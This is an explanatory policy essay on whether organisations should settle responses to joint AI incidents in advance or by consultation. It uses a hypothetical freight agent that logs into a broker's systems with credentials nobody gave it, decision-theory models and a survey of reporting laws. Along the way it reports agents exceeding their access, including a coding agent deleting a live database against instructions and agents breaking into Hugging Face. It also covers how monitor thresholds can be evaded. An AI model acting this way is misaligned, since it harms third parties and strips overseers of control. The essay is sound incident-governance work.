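# Standing principles or case-by-case consultation in joint responses to AI incidents

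## Who responds to a joint AI incident, and what they must decide

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights as harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others that also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. One company can often deal with an incident by itself, but a joint incident is one that no organisation can understand or stop alone, because several hold the evidence or the means of stopping it. Those organisations can agree in advance what each will do, or consult each other when an incident happens. Either way, they must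 also decide how sure of the facts they need to be before they act.

Suppose that a freight company books its shipments through an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. On a Friday evening, someone in the company's IT department notices the agent logging in to the systems of a customs broker the company has never dealt with, using credentials that nobody gave it. She can see the log-ins but not what led to them, because the model's developer holds the record of its instructions, reasoning and output. The broker finds that some of its clients' declarations have changed but does not know why, and the regulator reads about the incident in a newspaper on Monday morning.

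### Who can see what, and who can stop what

The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others. The EU's AI Act mostly uses the term "provider" instead, meaning the party that puts a system on the market under its own name, which can be a different company. If the freight company had bought its agent from a software vendor, that vendor would be the provider. The model's maker would be what *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, labels the "upstream provider", the supplier of the part that failed. The freight company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. The broker is an affected third party because it suffers the harm but neither built nor ran the system. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over some or all of the others.

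Developers know their models' limits and usual ways of failing, but, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, they do not know how customers will use them. Where customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can block particular users, cap how often they call the model, switch off features, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model altogether (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment corrections*, 2023). It can also return to an earlier version known to be safe (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). In the freight case, the developer could cut off this customer and leave everyone else's service running.

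The developer loses most of those powers once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone can then download and run the model. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer would probably have no logs either. If the freight company had run a downloaded model on its own machines, it would hold whatever evidence existed and be practically the only party able to turn the agent off.

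The deployer knows the setting well enough to tell which log-ins are normal, and it can disable the application or revoke the agent's credentials. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, observed that agents reach many tools and connected services at once, so isolating a single machine can leave the agent running elsewhere, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Deployers also tend to be smaller and less expert than developers, which matters when an incident starts outside working hours.

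An affected third party sees the damage and its own access records, but usually nothing of the agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga explains that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the step-by-step record of what it did, while the firms whose systems it entered hold the logs of those systems. The third party can lock the account and change its passwords, but it cannot stop the agent from entering another firm's systems. It may also wait a long time for an explanation. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach in 2026. Even with automated monitoring, responders need reports from people who notice something odd. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

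Regulators mainly see what others send them, but the EU's AI Office has unusually broad powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers over developers of general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the Commission may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A recall might stop the freight agent and every other service that runs on the same model. Christoph adds that the unit in charge is small. These powers seem better suited to the weeks after an incident than to its first hours.

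### Five decisions

The parties have to decide whom to tell, what evidence to share, whether to contain the agent, what to say in public and when to resume.

The freight company has different reasons for calling the developer, the broker and the regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, separates reporting from response. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority, which the law often requires within a fixed time. Response is the work of stopping and repairing the harm. Reporting the incident to the regulator therefore does not, by itself, help the broker.

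The developer's logs may contain the freight company's business data and may reveal how the developer's own systems work, so neither will want to give them to the broker unedited. Yet the logs may be the only way to find out what happened, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions and investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) therefore puts making forensic copies ahead of containment, since a hasty shutdown or reset can destroy the record.

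Containment is action that limits harm while an incident is under way, such as stopping a run, revoking credentials or suspending a model. Someone needs the authority to order it, and Gekker and colleagues list clear authority to take disruptive action as one condition of an effective response. Pre-delegated authority is advance permission for a named person or body to act without asking first. A sample table from the Coalition for Secure AI comes close to this. In it, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, the legal department is consulted, and the communications staff are informed. But all four roles belong to one organisation, and the table does not cover whether a deployer may insist that the developer suspend a model, or who pays if the suspension proves unnecessary.

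In the same table, the legal department is responsible for external communication, which is sensible enough for a single firm. In the freight case, a public statement by any of the four parties would implicitly be about the other three as well, perhaps before they had found out what happened themselves. The broker's clients would want a statement sooner than the developer's lawyers would.

Stand-down is the decision to end containment and resume normal work. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an organisation should restart by rebuilding from verified versions of its software and model, confirming that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and checking that the stronger controls would have caught the incident,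 for instance by replaying it. The parties' interests differ here too, because every day without the agent costs the freight company money, while the broker gains nothing from a restart and carries part of the risk.

### From automatic action to improvisation

A standing principle is a party's commitment, made before any incident, to act in a certain way or decide by a certain test when stated conditions occur. Its trigger is the observable condition that brings it into effect. In case-by-case consultation, the parties decide by discussion after an incident has begun, with no prior commitment on the outcome. Many arrangements fall between a rigid rule and no preparation at all.

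Under the most rigid principles, a trigger sets off the action without deliberation. One example from the October practices is automatic shutdown of the affected runs, with a pause for similar agents. Other principles take judgment to apply. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a deployer that has "reason to consider" that a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authority. The law fixes the consequence, but a person still has to decide whether the reason exists. This duty does not apply yet; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another.

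A duty to consult requires less: the parties commit in advance to talk within a set time, but leave open what action to take. For example, a contract might require the developer only to join a call within an hour of a request. The structured dialogue in Article 93 is similar but optional, since the AI Office may skip it. When the parties improvise, they have not even agreed to talk, and the IT employee starts by looking for the developer's phone number. Gekker and colleagues describe current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

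One arrangement can use different points on this range for different decisions. The broker couldn't have helped plan the response before that Friday because nobody knew which firm the agent would break into, so any promise to it had to be one-sided. The freight company and the developer might have agreed beforehand on the following terms.

| Decision | Arrangement | Point on the range | Checking before action |
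|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | If the agent enters an outside system, the freight company phones the developer and the system's owner within an hour | Automatic action | The log-in record only |
| What evidence to share | The developer hands over the logs it judges necessary to find the cause | Principle applied with judgment | The developer confirms that the logs concern this agent |
| Whether to contain the agent | Software revokes the agent's credentials when it uses one from outside an approved list | Automatic action | None beyond the alert |
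| Whether to suspend the model for all customers | The two companies talk within two hours, and the developer then decides | Duty to consult | Whatever the call turns up |
| What to say publicly | No prior agreement | Improvisation | Whatever each party happens to know |
| When to resume | The freight company talks to the developer and the harmed firm before any restart | Duty to consult | Cause found and repair tested |

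### When to decide, and how much to check first

When responders make a decision and how much they verify first are separate matters, though people often discuss them as one. Verification means checking that an incident is real, what caused it and who is affected. A standing principle can require thorough verification, and a decision reached by consultation can rest on very little. For example, the October practices include a standing principle that an organisation should not restart an agent until it has verified containment. They also call for humans to verify key facts and for a cross-check by AI models from outside the family that went wrong, as the National Law Review reports. By contrast, the freight company and the developer could consult in a ten-minute call on Friday night and agree to shut everything down with only one screenshot as evidence.

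Sometimes the facts determine which rules apply. The October practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an outsider had hidden a command in a document that the agent read (prompt injection), the resulting actions would count as instructed under the practices, and the freight case would fall outside the definition. On Friday evening, nobody can tell whether this happened. The agent's own explanation will not settle the question, and the Mitiga executive in TechRadar advises firms to treat such an account as only a claim.

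Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend whole systems needlessly if they fail to grasp how far an incident extends, which is a risk of acting too early. Acting too late lets the harm continue. One way to limit both risks is a provisional action, meaning containment that starts before verification is complete and lapses or comes up for review at a set time. If the block on the agent's credentials ended after 12 hours unless somebody renewed it, the freight company would lose half a day of bookings to a false alarm. In a real incident, the developer would have had those hours to read the logs.

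### The case for each side

One argument for settling more in advance is that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, as participants in the NIST workshop warned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Another is that preparation may speed up the response. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026), writing as head of Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, attributes the fastest responses to better preparation in three areas, including decisions about containment. That is a practitioner's impression from casework, but the Frontier Model Forum likewise expects organisations with tested procedures to do better than those that build them under pressure.

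A developer may also hesitate to pull a model because doing so risks its reputation, its revenue and perhaps a lawsuit, and less careful competitors may gain. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set triggers and assign decision-making authority beforehand, and to have customers agree in their contracts that restrictions may come. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

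The argument for consultation is that no one can foresee much about an incident. The field has not agreed on what counts as an incident, and Sidhu and colleagues list deciding when one begins and ends as an open problem. This makes it hard to write triggers that catch real events without raising false alarms. Containment can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer limits use of a model but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services and energy firms, and it has to contact other safety-critical users one by one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the technical expertise of model developers with deployers' better view of the setting. Until the two talk, neither may know enough to apply a principle well.

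How much to verify before acting is a separate question from whether to rely on standing principles or consultation. A person could consistently want firm principles and patient checking, or open consultation and very fast action. Those who would act on early signs argue that harm continues while investigators check. Others would wait, to avoid needless shutdowns and bad information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines that assume the analysis of causes is already finished will produce premature, unreliable reports.

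Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Economists and decision theorists have worked out when it is better to commit in advance and when to wait for information. Existing laws and contracts already settle some of the five decisions, and the joint incidents of 2026 strained those arrangements. Military alliances, health authorities and emergency services have faced the same choice for decades. The evidence also includes measured comparisons from fields such as stock trading and software security, and proposals for AI in particular.

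## What theory says about deciding in advance and about acting before the facts are checked

### When a rule pays for itself

To agree on terms for their agent, the freight company and the developer would have needed lawyers and engineers, and an incident covered by those terms might never have happened. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers a way to tell when such work is worthwhile. He calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a court settles it afterwards. A 55 mph speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a judge has to decide later which speeds were excessive.

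A rule costs more to write than a standard, since somebody has to work out the right answer for cases that haven't happened yet. It costs less to apply, since drivers, police and courts can look the answer up. Lawmakers pay to write the rule once, but it saves money at each use, so a rule makes most sense where similar cases recur. If a rule costs R more to write and saves s per use, it breaks even after R/s uses. Suppose that settling exactly when to revoke an agent's credentials costs $200,000 and saves $20,000 of managers' and lawyers' time per incident. The rule then breaks even at ten incidents. One freight company will probably never have ten, but a developer with thousands of customers might, which is a reason for the developer or a trade association to draft the rule. This calculation leaves out the value of speed. If the rule brought containment forward by even an hour in a serious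 incident, it could recover its cost in a single use.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. "Shut down any agent that logs in somewhere new" is a crude rule. It would stop a harmless agent whenever a broker changed its web address, and it would miss an agent doing damage on a system it was allowed to use. Adding exceptions would fix some of this, but the rule would take more work to draft. Comparing a crude rule with a careful judgment made during an incident therefore mixes the effect of detail with the effect of timing.

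A standing principle can be either a rule or a standard in Kaplow's sense. A promise to suspend an agent "whenever there is good reason" is closer to a standard. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators of the most capable AI models begin mostly with broad requirements of this sort, watch closely how developers meet them, and write more specific rules as knowledge grows. Their case depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They accept that more rules might be better if those assumptions fail. But they are writing about how companies should build and test models, where there are months to argue over what a broad requirement means, and people responding to an incident on a Friday evening don't have that time.

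### How often AI incidents repeat

Broad kinds of AI incident recur often. *Whose Risks Count?* pools 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Of the 1,901 that could be matched with company filings, 796 were system failures, in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. One of the three databases, the AI Incident Database, has a category for repeats called "incident variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as events whose causes, harms and system features resemble those of an earlier incident.

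Events that look alike can have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar injuries. Unexpected braking caused one, and a misread stop sign caused the other. A database built from news reports could easily record both as collisions with the same technical cause, but a repair rule based on the first would not have prevented the second.

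*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merged duplicates among 602 candidate reports about AI agents, leaving 487 records. In 92 of these, an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures had real consequences for someone. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and after repeated instructions to leave things alone. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts can serve as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble and a single research site supplied the largest block of reports.

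Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same objection more generally. A raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, so they estimated that the entries represented two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Kaplow's calculation would give very different answers depending on whether the number of uses came from the count of entries or the estimate of harms.

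A containment rule, however, is useful as long as the same symptom recurs. If an agent is using credentials that nobody gave it, revoking them makes sense whether an outsider tricked it or it went wrong by itself. The cause matters more for repairing and restarting the agent. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours rules for the first hour or two of an incident and judgment for much of what follows. That balance could shift as incident records improve. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish reconstructing a single incident from comparing many to find recurring contributing factors, and the second kind of work would let people write sensible rules about restarts.

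### Promises that stop paying

A party may gain by making a promise and then gain again by breaking it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analyzed this problem in economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never put up levees, they would live elsewhere. But once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people who foresee this build on the plain.

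The general argument takes two periods. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period, x₂ what they do in the second, π₂ the government's policy in the second, and S the value of the whole outcome to society. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses the policy at which

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself beforehand would add another term to the left-hand side, for the effect of the expected policy on what people do first:

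∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The two choices agree only if this term is zero, either because people don't look ahead or because their earlier actions make no difference. Otherwise, the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it can happen even when everyone is intelligent and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott add that the same paradox arises for a dominant firm whose rivals react to what they expect it to do.

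The same problem arises for a developer. Suppose that customers would pay $10m more in total for a model if they believed that its developer would disclose any incident within a day. The developer puts the chance of an incident at 20%. If one happened, disclosure would cost it $15m more than silence, even allowing for the chance that the story came out anyway. In advance, a promise that it means to keep is worth $10m − 0.2 × $15m = $7m. After an incident, the developer already has the $10m, and silence saves it $15m. Customers who foresee this won't pay extra for the promise, so the developer loses the $7m it could have gained if they had believed it.

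A contract can fix this if the penalty for breaking it exceeds $15m. If only half of concealed incidents come to light, the penalty has to exceed $30m. Reputation may also help deter concealment by a company that wants to sell again next year, but only where customers eventually find out.

Kydland and Prescott prefer simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest making the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is a problem for AI incidents, which will usually look like emergencies. If the company with something to hide is allowed to declare an emergency, it can abandon its promise exactly when the promise matters.

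### Leaving room for new information

Binding a party completely in advance would be best if no new information could arrive. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the case where it will. In its model, a person decides how much freedom to leave herself later, knowing that she will learn something only she can observe, such as how badly she needs money, and that she will be tempted to overspend. Beforehand, she values an outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where c is her spending, k her savings, θ the urgency of her need, and U and W the satisfaction she gets from spending and saving. When the moment comes, she will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), with β between 0 and 1, so she will give savings less weight than she had wanted.

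She should keep every option open if β is 1, because she then faces no temptation, and fix the amount now if θ never varies. Amador and colleagues found that when temptation and varying needs both matter, the best commitment always includes a minimum level of savings. Spending above a certain level would exceed what her earlier self would approve of, however urgent the need, so she gains nothing from being free to go that high. Under certain conditions on how her needs vary, the minimum is the only restriction she needs. The further her later wishes stray from her earlier ones, relative to how much her needs vary, the less freedom she should keep.

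A developer is tempted to disclose and contain too little. The counterpart of the savings floor would be a short list of things the developer must always do, such as keeping the logs, telling the owner of the affected system within an hour and blocking the agent's credentials, with freedom to do more. The broker might be tempted to demand too much, since it loses nothing in a shutdown. A ceiling would suit it better, perhaps a right to demand a suspension of at most 12 hours. Amador and colleagues derive ceilings as well as floors from the same mathematics, for example a cap on spending by governments that like spending more than their citizens do.

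The analogy is limited because the person in the model knows beforehand every need that might arise and how likely each one is, and later learns only which one does. Nobody could list the possible needs and their likelihoods for AI agents, which is probably a reason to leave more room for discretion than the model implies.

The conflict between commitment and flexibility also depends on private information. If an outsider could verify the person's needs, she could sign a contract that released the money only when the need was real, and the conflict would disappear. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) analyses tariff agreements where checking is possible but expensive. Governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap, but may exceed it only after verification that conditions justify doing so. The cap should be lower where one country's free choice hurts the others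 more, and higher where checking costs more. An incident agreement could work the same way. The freight company might be allowed to cut off an agent for half a day without verification, but need evidence to keep another firm's service down for a week.

Another way to allow exceptions is to make them unpleasant. Amador and colleagues had concluded that, with only two possible levels of need, the best commitment never wastes money. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected this by showing that the best contract can include waste. A person who must throw away some money to spend more will do so only if the need is great. Similarly, a developer could have the right to delay disclosure if it paid for an outside review it would rather avoid.

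### When to act before checking

The freight company can't tell on Friday evening whether the strange log-ins are a real incident. Let p be the probability that they are, h the harm per hour in a real incident if nobody contains the agent, and T the number of hours verification takes. Let c be the hourly loss from containing an agent that turns out to be harmless, and K the one-off loss, such as ruined work or a customer who leaves for good.

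If the company waits and the incident is real, the harm runs for T hours, so waiting has an expected cost of p·h·T. If the company acts at once and the alarm is false, it spends c·T + K for nothing, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·(c·T + K). A real incident would require containment sooner or later anyway, so its cost falls on both sides and cancels. The company should therefore act first when

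p·h·T > (1 − p)·(c·T + K),

which is the same as requiring p to exceed (c·T + K) / (h·T + c·T + K).

Suppose, for illustration, that h is $2m, c is $0.1m and T is six hours. If K is zero, T cancels and the threshold is 0.1/2.1, or about 4.8%, so the company should block the agent even if it thinks the alarm is probably false. If K is $3m, the threshold rises to 3.6/15.6, or about 23%. At a 10% chance of a real incident, waiting has an expected cost of $1.2m. Acting has an expected cost of $0.54m if K is zero and $3.24m if K is $3m, so the company should act in the first case and wait in the second.

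| Hours needed to verify | Threshold for p if K = 0 | Threshold for p if K = $3m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 61% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 23% |
| 24 | 4.8% | 10% |
| 72 | 4.8% | 6.6% |

How quickly a company can verify the facts affects its decision only when a mistake would be hard to undo. In that case, a company that can check within the hour should usually do so before acting, and one that needs three days should act on fairly weak evidence.

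K depends heavily on what the company does. Revoking one agent's credentials for a few hours may do almost no harm beyond the delay. Suspending a model for every customer could interrupt work that nobody can resume, and some of those customers won't come back. A sensible agreement would therefore tie early, uncertain alarms to actions that somebody can quickly reverse, and require better evidence for anything larger. Engineers can also lower K beforehand, for example by having agents save their work as they go.

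A company can also make a quick check before deciding whether to act. Suppose that, with p at 10% and K at $3m, half an hour spent checking the access records would clear 80% of false alarms and never clear a real one. If the company checked first and contained whatever was left, its expected cost would be about $0.74m: $0.1m for half an hour of possible harm and $0.64m for the false alarms the check did not clear. That is less than the expected cost of either waiting for the full investigation or acting at once.

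The test assumes that containment works. If the agent can still reach other connected services after the company cuts it off, and blocking it stops only half the harm, the threshold with K at zero rises from 4.8% to about 9%. The test also assumes that a real incident would need containment anyway. If it didn't, the company would bear an unnecessary cost even when the alarm was real, and the threshold with K at $3m would be 30% instead of 23%. Finally, the test weighs every dollar equally, so a 1% chance of losing $1bn counts the same as a certain loss of $10m. A firm should act sooner if the larger loss would bankrupt it.

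The formula also assumes that verification settles the matter after T hours. Often it won't, and the company will have to decide again with a new estimate of p. If it has already acted, it has already spent K, so only the hourly cost of continuing counts and the lower threshold of 4.8% applies. With p at 15%, a company could reasonably leave a running agent on, yet keep the agent off if it had already shut it down. This is one reason to review a provisional action at a fixed time, with someone present who bears the cost of keeping the agent off.

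### The cost of asking everyone

If containment requires the consent of five parties, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In a real incident with the figures above, a failure to agree that left the agent running for six hours would cost $12m, so the 41% chance of failure adds about $4.9m to the expected harm. For the group to have a 90% chance of agreeing in time, each party would need about a 98% chance. Military alliances that decide by consensus have faced a similar problem for decades.

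Independence is a strong assumption. If the same things delay all five parties, such as a weekend or a failed conference line, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of agreement could be as high as 90%. If one party's reasons for saying yes are another's reasons for saying no, it could be as low as 50%.

Requiring only four of the five to agree raises the chance of a timely response from 59% to 92%. Letting any one party act alone makes a timely response almost certain but also multiplies mistakes. If each of the five would wrongly order a shutdown in 5% of weeks, at least one of them will do so in about 23% of weeks. Whether that is tolerable again depends on K. On these numbers, it seems easy to defend authorizing one party in advance to take a minor, temporary step, with wider agreement required to extend it. A restart is different because a missing signature then leaves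 the agent off, which is the safer failure.

### False alarms and badly set triggers

The estimate of p usually depends on a monitor, and most of a good monitor's alarms can still be false. Suppose that one agent run in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a monitor flags 95% of those runs and 1% of the sound ones. In 100,000 runs it raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so p is about 8.7% for any given alarm. That is high enough to justify a block that is free to reverse but too low to justify one with a K of $3m. To avoid $12m of harm from each real incident, the company would spend about $6.3m on needless containment with the first block and $38m with the second. If the monitor flagged 5% of sound runs, p would fall below 2%, and even the block that is free to reverse would not be worthwhile.

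Repeated false alarms also make people slower to respond. After the tenth, the IT employee may not look right away. If each false alarm makes her two percentage points more likely to ignore the next real incident, it adds a cost of 0.02 × $12m = $0.24m to K on the right-hand side of the inequality. That raises the lower threshold from 4.8% to about 6.5%. The effect of a single alarm is modest, but it accumulates, and a team that has stopped responding gets no benefit from even a well-calculated trigger.

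Some triggers instead miss incidents that they should catch. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applied them to ten documented incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents needed escalation, two needed an alert, and three needed no action. Those three included an alleged plot to make the poison ricin and a case in which nobody passed on a credible warning. The exercise was small and used hand-picked cases, but it exposed weaknesses that also appear in current laws.

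The most common approach is to wait for confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may know its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief does with them. A trigger that requires proof of injury or damage in effect sets the threshold for p at 100%, which the inequality supports only if waiting does almost no harm. They propose that a few events, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of a developer's control over its model, trigger escalation whether or not harm has followed. Health authorities already treat a single case of smallpox this way.

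A trigger applied to one event at a time can also miss harm that accumulates. At the peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that any one image might rate only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole series would rate 4 or 5. Only a criterion that grouped incidents with a shared cause captured the cumulative harm. In the inequality, the responder had been using the h of a single image to make a decision about all of them.

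Other harms occur continuously. OpenAI has reported that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so a trigger based on the existence of such cases would always be on, and responders would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The trigger would then be an unusual change in the rate of harm.

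### What the models leave out

The act-first test applies to a single decision-maker who bears all the costs, but in a joint incident the costs fall on different firms. Suppose that the broker suffers $1.9m of the $2m hourly harm and the freight company only $0.1m. If the freight company counted only its own losses, it would block the agent when p exceeded 50% with K at zero, or 86% with K at $3m. With both firms' harm counted, those thresholds are 4.8% and 23%. Liability can correct this by making the freight company pay for the broker's losses. It can also discourage early action if lawyers fear that a court will read a prompt shutdown as an admission of fault or that customers will sue over a needless one.

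Rivalry raises K, because competitors may gain from a suspension. If a shared principle bound all developers to suspend in the same circumstances, fewer customers could switch to a rival, so each developer would lose less by acting early. Each would still prefer that the principle bind only its rivals. Laboratory experiments with uncertain thresholds have found that cooperation is harder still when nobody knows how much of it is enough.

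The models also take p as given, but often only the developer has the logs needed to estimate it. A developer that wants to avoid a shutdown can describe the evidence as weaker than it is, or say nothing. Public disclosures give some reason to worry about this. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents (1.7%) in their US securities filings. Another 23 incidents (about 1%) led a company to revise its stated risks and refer to the incident. Strategic silence could explain these figures, but so could disclosure law. Companies must disclose what matters to investors, and one incident at a firm the size of Alphabet may not. The filings therefore can't show how often a company kept quiet about something its partners needed to know.

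Finally, a trigger that works against accidents may fail against people who have read it. Kydland and Prescott described economic planning as a game against rational agents rather than against nature, and defence against attackers is also such a game. An attacker who knows that a monitor reacts to 50 log-ins an hour will stay below that number. If attackers know that a certain alarm shuts down the freight company's bookings, they can set it off on purpose, either to stop the bookings or to wear out the staff before a real attack. Kydland and Prescott note that the best strategy in some games is partly random, and a company might vary its thresholds or keep them secret. But they also wanted rules simple and public enough for everyone to notice a breach. The developer could publish what it will do and how quickly, and show the exact thresholds only to an auditor, though the broker would then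 have to trust the auditor.

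## What present rules settle in advance and what they leave to consultation

The freight company's terms were hypothetical. Actual commitments are spread across laws, official guidance, industry agreements and company policies, and nearly all date from 2024 or later. Most of the firm ones are to notify someone, and hardly any require two organisations to act together.

The most detailed guidance is the list of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. Its title refers to "super intelligence", or "SI", the term an executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains. The agencies were most concerned with unreleased AI agents that have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary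 SI incident practices*. A freight company could use parts of the list, though the agencies did not write it for such companies.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Laws are most exact about how soon a developer must report an incident to the government. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares both with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and other periods for other harms.

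The AI Act has obliged developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, whether or not they sign the voluntary Code, and the AI Office has had power to enforce this since August 2026. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while other developers have to show it some other way. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should weaken one argument for delaying a report, although a court hearing a customer's lawsuit might treat the report differently.

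Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, 15 days to report most serious incidents. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The duty to report begins once a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later, which partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that assume a finished analysis. Until it has told the authority, the provider may not investigate in ways that alter the system and could spoil the evidence. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

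None of this is likely to matter much yet, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the main rules for those do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Of the reporting deadlines described so far, SB 53's and the Code's are the ones that matter today.

If the freight agent's break-in put nobody in physical danger, SB 53's 24-hour deadline would not apply. The break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which would give the developer five days to tell the AI Office. At the $2m of harm an hour assumed earlier, an agent left running for five days would do $240m of damage. A five-day deadline can help a regulator monitor the industry, but someone other than the regulator would have to stop the agent.

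A deadline also needs a penalty to enforce it. In the earlier example, silence saved the developer $15m, so with an even chance of discovery, the penalty had to exceed $30m to deter it. SB 53's maximum is $1m, and the RAISE Act's is $3m for repeat violations. Neither would deter that developer by itself, though it would probably also lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken the law. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so its maximum would exceed $30m for a company with sales above about $1bn.

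### Incidents that the deadlines miss

Some incidents fit none of the legal categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes this point about agents that filled a German wiki with their own material, an incident that was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the Code.

Joint incidents pose a further problem because Article 73 assumes one system with one provider. Suppose the freight agent passes a wrong customs code to the broker's agent, which files it on 4,000 declarations. Each provider could honestly believe the other's system was at fault. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so both might have to report. But they could report to authorities in different countries, and nobody would have both reports unless those authorities shared them.

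The US agencies cover a wider range of events, including the "control near-miss", which they define as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review reports that, after meeting its legal duties, an organisation should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about both incidents and near misses, emphasising what the agent did without permission and why.

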